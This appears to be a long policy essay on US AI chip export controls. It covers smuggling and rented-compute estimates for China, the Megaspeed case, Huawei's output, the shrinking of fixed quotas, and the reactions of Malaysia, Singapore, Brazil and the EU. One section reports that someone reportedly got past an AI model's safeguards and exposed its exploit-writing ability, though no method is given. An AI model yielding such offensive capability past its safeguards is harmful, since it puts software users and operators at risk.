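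Nobody has offered Malaysia a bargain over chips, mainly because most countries have little to trade. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sweden was working on a bomb and could have built one, so its restraint was valuable to Washington and Moscow. Malaysia cannot threaten to build a chipmaker like TSMC. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. With so few competitors, a supplier can ration chips without anyone's consent.

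Malaysia can offer to help stop chip diversion. The Diffusion Rule would have doubled the cap for countries that gave such help, but a bigger quota is not a right, and each country would have had to negotiate for it separately with Washington.

The nuclear bargain was also possible because the parties could define what they were forbidding. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs generally need about 90 per cent, so an inspector can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. An H100 has no comparable property, and states have not agreed on which AI models, if any, a country should promise not to build. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted the same outcome, because neither would gain if countries such as Sweden acquired nuclear weapons. China, by contrast, is the main target of the chip controls, and it would have to accept any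 treaty that applied them generally. Belfield has proposed an agreement on the nuclear model, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips, but no government has offered such a deal.

### Who writes the control lists

Countries that export sensitive goods have sometimes decided together what to control, without giving the target countries a say. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on the control lists unanimously and in private, and any one of them could block an exception for a sale that another member wanted to make. Because the United States needed its allies' agreement, they were able over the years to force it to relax controls on many items.

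The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Kumar cites it as evidence that a system for sorting countries can improve, since more states take part, and they publish their lists and review them regularly. It has 42 members, including Russia, India, Mexico and South Africa. Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries that BIS added in November are not members, and neither is China.

The lists still depend on consensus, so one member can stop a new entry. Kumar writes that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips and other emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that the United States has instead worked with smaller groups of allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. This gives Russia's neighbours good reason to be wary of giving every affected state a veto.

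The Wassenaar Arrangement would not resolve Brazil's complaint even if it worked perfectly, because its members agree on which goods to control but each decides alone which countries may receive them. Even if Brazil joined and helped write the entry for AI chips, a seller could still need an American licence to ship them there. CoCom's members at least chose their target countries together, whereas the US Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list for H100s without asking any other government.

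## Whether rationing withstands diversion, rented compute and Chinese chips

The United States requires chip licences in Brazil and Malaysia to keep compute from reaching China, but China gets a lot of it anyway. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written before the November 2026 rule, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source that could be counted or guessed at, in H100-equivalents:

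| Source | Median estimate | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague who started instead from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models reached nearly the same total. That total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Just over half of it came through smuggling and renting, the two gaps that the November rule is supposed to close. The estimates for these two sources also have the widest ranges.

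### Smuggled chips

The most careful estimate of smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of the compute inside China.

Epoch AI's final figure blends two estimates. On the supply side, it added up every public allegation of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. The result was 530,000. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by what each seems to sell, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000.

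The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is Megaspeed, and in the other American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

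Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published Egan's report, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method behind it. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Customs records provide separate evidence about diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone. They also point out that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, but this is weaker evidence because China records where a server was made,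 Taiwan records where it was shipped, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs and far more than an ordinary one.

Nanos and colleagues believe that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included, so that would be

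1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.07 million H100s,

and more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. This is well above Epoch AI's median but inside its range, and it covers most of another year.

There is very little direct documentary proof by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months, as well as 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem, and smugglers usually leave no paperwork. But any figure in the hundreds of thousands is based on inference. Smugglers had probably brought in several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a million is possible.

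The controls raise the price of even the chips that get through. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300s reached $2.8 million in November 2026. Nvidia also won't service smuggled chips. For a Chinese company with plenty of money, the controls mainly make chips much more expensive rather than unavailable.

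### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business, took its present name in 2023 and within about two years was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware up to November 2025, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the contents of Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000, most of them probably from the Blackwell generation, have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s.

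Nobody has shown publicly that the missing chips are in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are. The Entity List notice of November 2026 doesn't settle the question, because BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The seven firms are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries, a Thai one, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. BIS will presume against any licence to supply them. Investigations in Singapore and the United States are still open, and Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

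BIS was slow to list Megaspeed. American investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS did not list the company for another seventeen months, and by then Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive were a national scandal. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it stalled the listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted it.

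BIS is also small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2024 to police exports of everything from machine tools to toxins, while Megaspeed alone imported 24 times that much in Nvidia hardware. In 2023 a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Prosecutors do win cases. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s before the Justice Department broke it up in December 2025. At about $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, or around 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the total.

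The government has been slow to close gaps in its chip controls, and more inspectors would not fix that. Former officials told Allen, a technology analyst who testified to Congress, that the government knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 defeated its first controls. BIS did not act until October 2023, and Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that period exceeded $9 billion. The delay over rented compute was even longer.

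### Rented compute

Zakaria calls the figure for rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". The median estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents comes from a list of data centres that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, with a range for the size of each and a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A separate post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent. Zakaria's median would be about 11 per cent of that, so it is at least not absurdly high.

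The distance to Shanghai matters little when Chinese firms train large models on these chips, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, inside one building. Zakaria had doubted that such training was possible, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information, chips outside China made up the vast majority of the Nvidia hardware available to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Rented chips were therefore a substitute for owned ones, and before November most of this renting was legal.

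The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that, a few days before the rule, several Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity in Southeast Asia because they feared that the scandal at Nvidia would bring new restrictions. According to Downing, Nvidia had already begun to require partners abroad to keep 51 per cent of their capacity for customers from elsewhere.

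The contracts at risk include about $3 billion in leases between Nscale, a British company that rents out compute, and Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One lease would give Tencent use of 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. At roughly 2.5 H100s each, that is 15,000 H100-equivalents, about twenty times the rule's licensing threshold.

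The first reports suggest that the rule is hurting Chinese AI companies. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the start-up Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that Moonshot has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has also dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move as much as half of its budget to Chinese suppliers. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity.

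This evidence covers only two weeks, though, and concerns plans more than lost compute. Data centres with Chinese tenants have until 17 February to get a licence, so many of the chips are presumably still running. The big Chinese companies told Reuters's sources they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Export controls apply only to chips that leave the country, so the rule is stricter about a server in Johor than about the same server in Texas.

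### What China can make for itself

Huawei made about three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute in Zakaria's table. In a September comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Nvidia's larger number of chips explains a factor of about four, and the rest of the gap comes from chip quality. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

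Huawei's chips compare worst with Nvidia's on arithmetic speed. But when a model answers questions, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. Its software, however, is much less mature than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware.

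The main limit on Huawei's chip production is fast memory. China makes little of it, and the United States restricts its sale to China. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory. Another third, about 510,000 chips, use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China makes for it that year, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

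A falling share doesn't have to mean less compute. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times a year, 1 per cent of it in 2028 would be

23 million × 2.5² × 0.01 ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents,

more than Huawei makes today. China could fall further behind the United States and still have enough for many of the uses that worry Amodei.

Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance now want to buy more Chinese chips than the factories can make. This fits Jensen Huang's argument that the controls drive customers to Huawei. But revenue and orders alone can't produce memory or better lithography machines, which weakens the case that those customers will soon make Huawei a match for Nvidia. The November rule also made things harder for China's other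 chip designers. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them towards much older production processes.

The same shortage limits what Huawei can sell abroad, because every chip it exports is one that Chinese companies such as Tencent can't have. That makes it harder for countries the United States turns away to switch to Huawei chips, as David Sacks fears they will. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Even 3,000 of Huawei's best chips of that year would have provided only about 2,300 H100-equivalents, little more than the single Johor data centre described earlier. Huawei may have more chips to spare by 2030, but for now it is not much of an alternative for Brazil or Malaysia.

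### Doing more with fewer chips

Hardware controls could also fail if AI needs less hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this argument, citing mainly DeepSeek, which released a model close to the American frontier despite the controls' limits on its chips. It did so by managing memory better and training partly on synthetic data.

Efficiency gains don't remove the advantage of having more chips, because they help everyone. An American laboratory with several times DeepSeek's compute can copy its methods and train a better model, or run more copies of a comparable one.

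Countries with few chips can also use openly released models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, without paying to train them. But they depend on someone with a large cluster to train the next version, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that the controls are meant to slow down. If the controls work, these countries will have fewer good open models to use.

The results so far are awkward for supporters of the controls. In October 2026, according to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers had got that close after four years of controls and with far less compute. The researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months, but in Parekh's account that depended on whether American companies could fully stop Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. Some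 coverage, such as *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), instead attributes the threat to several pressures, including export controls. The DeepSeek estimate was also made before the November rule.

The controls have not yet been tested on their own, because until 2026 Chinese developers could make up for missing chips with smuggled chips, rented chips and answers from other companies' models. The United States and its AI companies are now trying to cut off all three sources at once. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that chips were the bottleneck. Even then, the controls would still have some use, because a country also needs chips to run a good model millions of times.

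### How large the American lead could be by 2030

Rhodium Group tried to estimate what stricter or looser policy would do. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is.

In its permissive scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. The lead doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. What happens after that depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

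| American lead in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the lead in both columns. But a strict policy with fast Chinese growth produces the same lead, 5 times, as a permissive policy with slow growth. If Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast, and selling freely would have kept it slow, the United States gains nothing by 2030 from being strict. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, the United States gains a great deal from strict controls.

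Epoch AI's work on Huawei supports the second view, at least for this decade. The obstacles it describes are memory and lithography, which larger orders from companies like Tencent would not remove. Beijing was also pressing companies to buy Chinese chips while the United States was still licensing H200s. The outlook after 2030 is less clear, because Huawei plans to start stacking its processors in layers to compensate for its weaker manufacturing.

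Even on the strict path, most of the gain could be temporary. A 12-fold lead in 2027 that shrinks to fivefold by 2030 is what Amodei wants if AI is about to start improving itself, but it would do too little to justify the restrictions if it isn't. Rhodium Group doubts that the United States will fully commit to either path, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the balance of influence in the White House keeps shifting. Nvidia complicated the permissive path on 17 November by announcing that it would halt all sales to China.

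### How a fixed quota shrinks

China's share of the world's compute depends on several policies. A country under a quota has a simpler problem, which is that the rest of the market keeps growing. The compute of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Take a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents, about what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries, and compare it with Nvidia's output for 2026:

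50,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 0.22 per cent.

After three years of growth at 2.5 times a year, the same output would be 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as large:

50,000 ÷ (23,000,000 × 15.6) ≈ 0.014 per cent.

The country's share falls from one part in 460 to about one part in 7,200. To keep its original share, it would need a cap of about 780,000. Nvidia's output is only part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips added another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Counting them would make both shares smaller, but the country's share would still fall by about 94 per cent in three years.

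In another sense, the cap gets looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given model halves every eight months, the rate Egan cites, three years brings four and a half halvings, and the 50,000 H100-equivalents could then do what takes more than a million today. A fixed quota therefore does close to the opposite of what a safety rule should do, because it leaves a country further and further behind its competitors while doing less and less to stop it from gaining any particular dangerous ability.

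BIS could raise a cap every year, but it would then be publicly choosing each country's share of the world's compute each time. The November rule avoids this by having no published quotas, but its threshold for Chinese tenants is a fixed number, so it will shrink in relative terms as a fixed cap would.

### Slowing China and restricting Malaysia

The controls have slowed China to some degree. Chinese companies pay more for smuggled chips or wait for Huawei's, and since November they have been scaling back their plans. The evidence that restricting third countries contributed to this is much weaker.

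The setbacks at Moonshot and Z.AI come from losing rented compute. The rule cuts off this compute through its control on data centres with Chinese customers, which applies in any country and to any owner. That control would work just as well if BIS had never listed Malaysia. The licence requirement for Malaysian buyers would not have stopped the largest known or suspected case of renting in the country, because the company involved, Oracle, is American and needs no country licence there.

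The case for country licences is stronger when it comes to smuggling. Megaspeed's missing chips were supposed to be in Southeast Asia, and a licence application would have given BIS a chance to ask who Megaspeed was before the company imported $4.6 billion of hardware. BIS might well have approved the application anyway, given how long it took to act on what it already knew. None of these smuggling cases involves Brazil, though C4ADS did trace diverted chips through India, which is not on the list. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States itself.

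The chips that Malaysians use themselves have little effect on the American lead over China. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's import data, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Rhodium Group's ratios include a chip in Malaysia only if a Chinese firm can use it. If BIS refused every chip that a Malaysian hospital wanted for its own patients, the American lead would change only if those chips went to an American buyer instead.

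## How governments have answered chip controls

Two days after BIS announced the licence requirement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told the country's data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has good reason to resent the requirement if the chips that Malaysians use themselves barely affect the American lead over China. But it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and many of those data centres would be worth little without American chips, so a quarrel that interrupted the supply would hurt Malaysia far more than it would hurt the United States.

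The governments that objected to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 did so more loudly, and the United States withdrew the rule, though it is less clear that their objections were the reason.

### The middle tier protests

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced the rule. Its commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, although all 27 share a single market. If a Polish company had reached its country's cap and tried to buy chips from a German one, American re-export rules would still have applied, so the United States would in effect have been regulating trade between two EU members.

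Poland hosts about 10,000 American troops and had taken over the rotating presidency of the EU Council two weeks earlier. Its ministers complained in public. Switzerland raised the matter with Washington. It had recently opened Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and a second machine of that size would have used about a fifth of the Swiss cap.

India bargained instead. When Narendra Modi visited the White House in February, the two governments promised a "roadmap" for building large-scale AI infrastructure of American origin in India. Israeli buyers would have faced a cap even though Nvidia's engineers in Israel design much of the hardware that links the company's chips together.

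American companies made many of the same complaints. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" on the day it came out. In late February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged Trump to drop the limits on middle-tier countries. He said the limits would offend friends such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, and warned that such countries would turn to China. But Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a stricter exception for small orders.

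When BIS dropped the rule in May, it cited the burden on American companies and said the rule would have "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries". The diplomatic reason probably mattered less. The Commission had already put its concerns to Biden's officials, who published the rule anyway, and no middle-tier government is known to have retaliated between January and May. But by May the US had a new president. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Riyadh, where Nvidia was agreeing to sell chips to a Saudi company. The Gulf states were middle-tier countries with a lot of money to spend.

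The protests may have had a more lasting effect on which countries the United States restricts now. The list of November 2026 added no European country, and it left out India and Israel. C4ADS traced diverted chips through India, so if BIS had gone only by evidence of diversion, India would have been a better candidate than Brazil. India has also moved closer to Washington. In February 2026 it signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the AI supply chain. But Singapore had signed two months earlier, and BIS still put it on the list.

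### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore's technology and trade ministries responded to the new rule on 17 November without calling it unfair. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies and did not condone firms that used a link to Singapore to get round other countries' laws.

The same day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. Most never enter the country. Wong thought Singapore could manage some loss of this trade, and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres run themselves.

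A week later he said in Canberra, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that Singapore was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". BIS officials have no authority to search a building in Singapore without its government's permission. By inviting them, Singapore maintains that American law does not bind it, while giving BIS much of what it would get if the law did. The exchange has been uneven so far. The journalist Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, reports that Singapore had asked the United States for information for its own investigation, and that the prime minister said it had not received all of it.

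*S'pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, speaking in Beijing on 21 November, was confident that the country's strong ties with the United States would secure the chips it needs. He also welcomed Chinese investment, provided it was genuine. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praising Singapore's cooperation and promising that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. The two governments have also agreed to work out practical arrangements for Singaporean users. But the licence requirement still stands, and nobody has published what a company must do to count as trustworthy.

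### Malaysia asks who has the chips

BIS put Malaysia on its list of restricted countries even though Malaysia was already cooperating. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring its own permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS announced its rule, the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

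After the announcement, Johari sought clarification from the United States about licensing and about data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, and questioned how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that the government had ordered the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed or the six other firms on the Entity List.

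Johari's question is embarrassing for both governments. Malaysia approved the buildings without tracking what went into them, and the United States expects Malaysia to police the trade even though Nvidia and its distributors hold most of its records.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, sounded more defiant in parliament the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept a ban on Chinese companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, and had told Trump so in Manila.

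This refusal has little to do with the November rule, which covers the chips that enter Malaysia and who may rent them. A Chinese company can build a chip factory in Penang without breaching it. Anwar was defending a different part of the economy, which matters a great deal to Malaysia. But he accepted the American condition on the chips in Malaysia's data centres, saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

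Thailand and Indonesia have resisted even less. Kirida Bhaopichitr, a Thai vice-minister for commerce, said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", she told CNBC. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them. Ang reports that earlier in 2026 Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local office in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks with the AI processors missing.

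Brazil had the most to complain about, since the rule names no Brazilian company and presents no specific evidence of diversion there, as Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. The government's public response was mild. It was assessing the impact, according to the headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Its immediate worry was the purchase of a supercomputer for a billion reais, roughly $200 million. Officials told Folha (*Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval*, 2026) that the purchase would now need Washington's approval because the main suppliers of the required technology are Nvidia and AMD.

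### American owners on foreign soil

The exemption for companies with American parents makes the rule more than an inconvenience to these governments. Brazil's Redata programme offers tax breaks for building data centres. Queiroz notes that a Brazilian company using the programme may have to wait for an American licence, while an American company making the same investment does not need one. The tax breaks could therefore go mainly to data centres owned by American companies.

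Whether that matters depends on which kind of sovereign compute a country wants. If Brazil wants compute on its own soil, Microsoft's building in São Paulo serves as well as a Brazilian-owned one, since Brazil can tax it, apply its data-protection law there and, in an extreme case, cut off the electricity. But the exemption works against the goal of having Brazilians own the compute, because it makes chips easier for foreign owners to get. Ownership also affects whose law governs the machines. The United States can order an American parent company to stop serving a customer, and since 2018 its courts have been able to require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

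Reselling chips within Brazil now requires an American licence, so owning them does not give the country full control. In their *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities that take place in a country from those of companies headquartered there, and warn that neither alone proves government control. A country can have a busy industry but make few of the decisions about it. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the 137 kinds of activity they track, including testing finished chips, but Vietnamese firms supply only one.

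The exemption also affects what each government knows. The exempt companies must send BIS monthly reports that, according to Queiroz, identify the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities and the recipients. So BIS will have a running record of the chips that American companies bring into Malaysia, while Malaysia's trade minister is asking parliament how he is supposed to find out who imports them.

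BIS has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or a lower standing in its export control system, and either penalty could affect much more than AI. The American regulations sort countries into groups that help decide which goods exporters can send without a licence, so a move to a lower group might delay ordinary equipment for an electronics factory. Import restrictions could be worse for a country such as Malaysia, whose semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit (more than $50 billion), according to The News International.

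BIS would decide what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that, like Singapore, says it does not enforce American controls is therefore safe only as long as its other measures satisfy BIS. This helps explain why Singapore followed its statement of principle by offering inspections.

### Three weeks without Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a US restriction on AI models rather than chips affected countries nowhere near the restricted list. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that somebody had found a way past the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

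Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used them in their daily work lost access in the middle of tasks, usually with no right to compensation. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos, the more specialised model. International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

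Lawyers had generally assumed that letting a foreigner use American software over the internet was not an export. Woodward and Rogoyski report that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Five months later, BIS also abandoned its old position on rented chips.

The letter had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies. France had been in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, and its president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. There is little evidence that his protest led to Fable's return. Anthropic had tightened the safeguards that reportedly caused the alarm, and the order had also cut off Americans, which was almost certainly unintended.

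Woodward and Rogoyski compare the affair to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis after that. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison fits the motive better than the remedy. Galileo was slow and expensive to build, but once its satellites were up, Europe had a signal that did the same job. A country that trains a model as good as Fable has to train another within a year or so to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this. They think almost no country can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but many could run existing models on machines they control.

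The hardware for that is modest. The most capable open model they discuss, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, those take up 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5.

Eighteen H100s could hold one copy of the model, and three ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some spare memory for running it. A ministry serving thousands of users would need more chips, but far fewer than a training cluster uses.

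A government that fell back on Kimi K3 would also be getting a weaker model. In tests by the British and American AI safety institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models reached 28.5. That difference would matter to a government that wanted to use Fable to find holes in its own defences. Kimi K3 comes from China, which could also stop its companies from releasing their best models.

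### National data centres with American chips

Governments usually respond to dependence on foreign computing power by building capacity at home. India's government has committed about $1.2 billion to its IndiaAI Mission, which by early 2026 offered researchers and start-ups some 38,000 chips at subsidised rents of under a dollar an hour. The first batch of 18,693, announced two weeks after the AI Diffusion Rule came out, included 14,376 H100s and H200s. If the suppliers had imported all of those H100s and H200s under the rule, they would have used 29 per cent of India's cap. Most of the other chips in the batch were also American designs, from companies such as AMD and Intel.

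The EU's plans are larger. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One such site in Poland would have needed twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed. No European company makes a suitable chip. In August 2025, seven months after the Commission objected to American conditions, the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to accept some of those conditions by adopting security requirements in line with American ones. In return, the United States would "endeavour" to make the exports easier.

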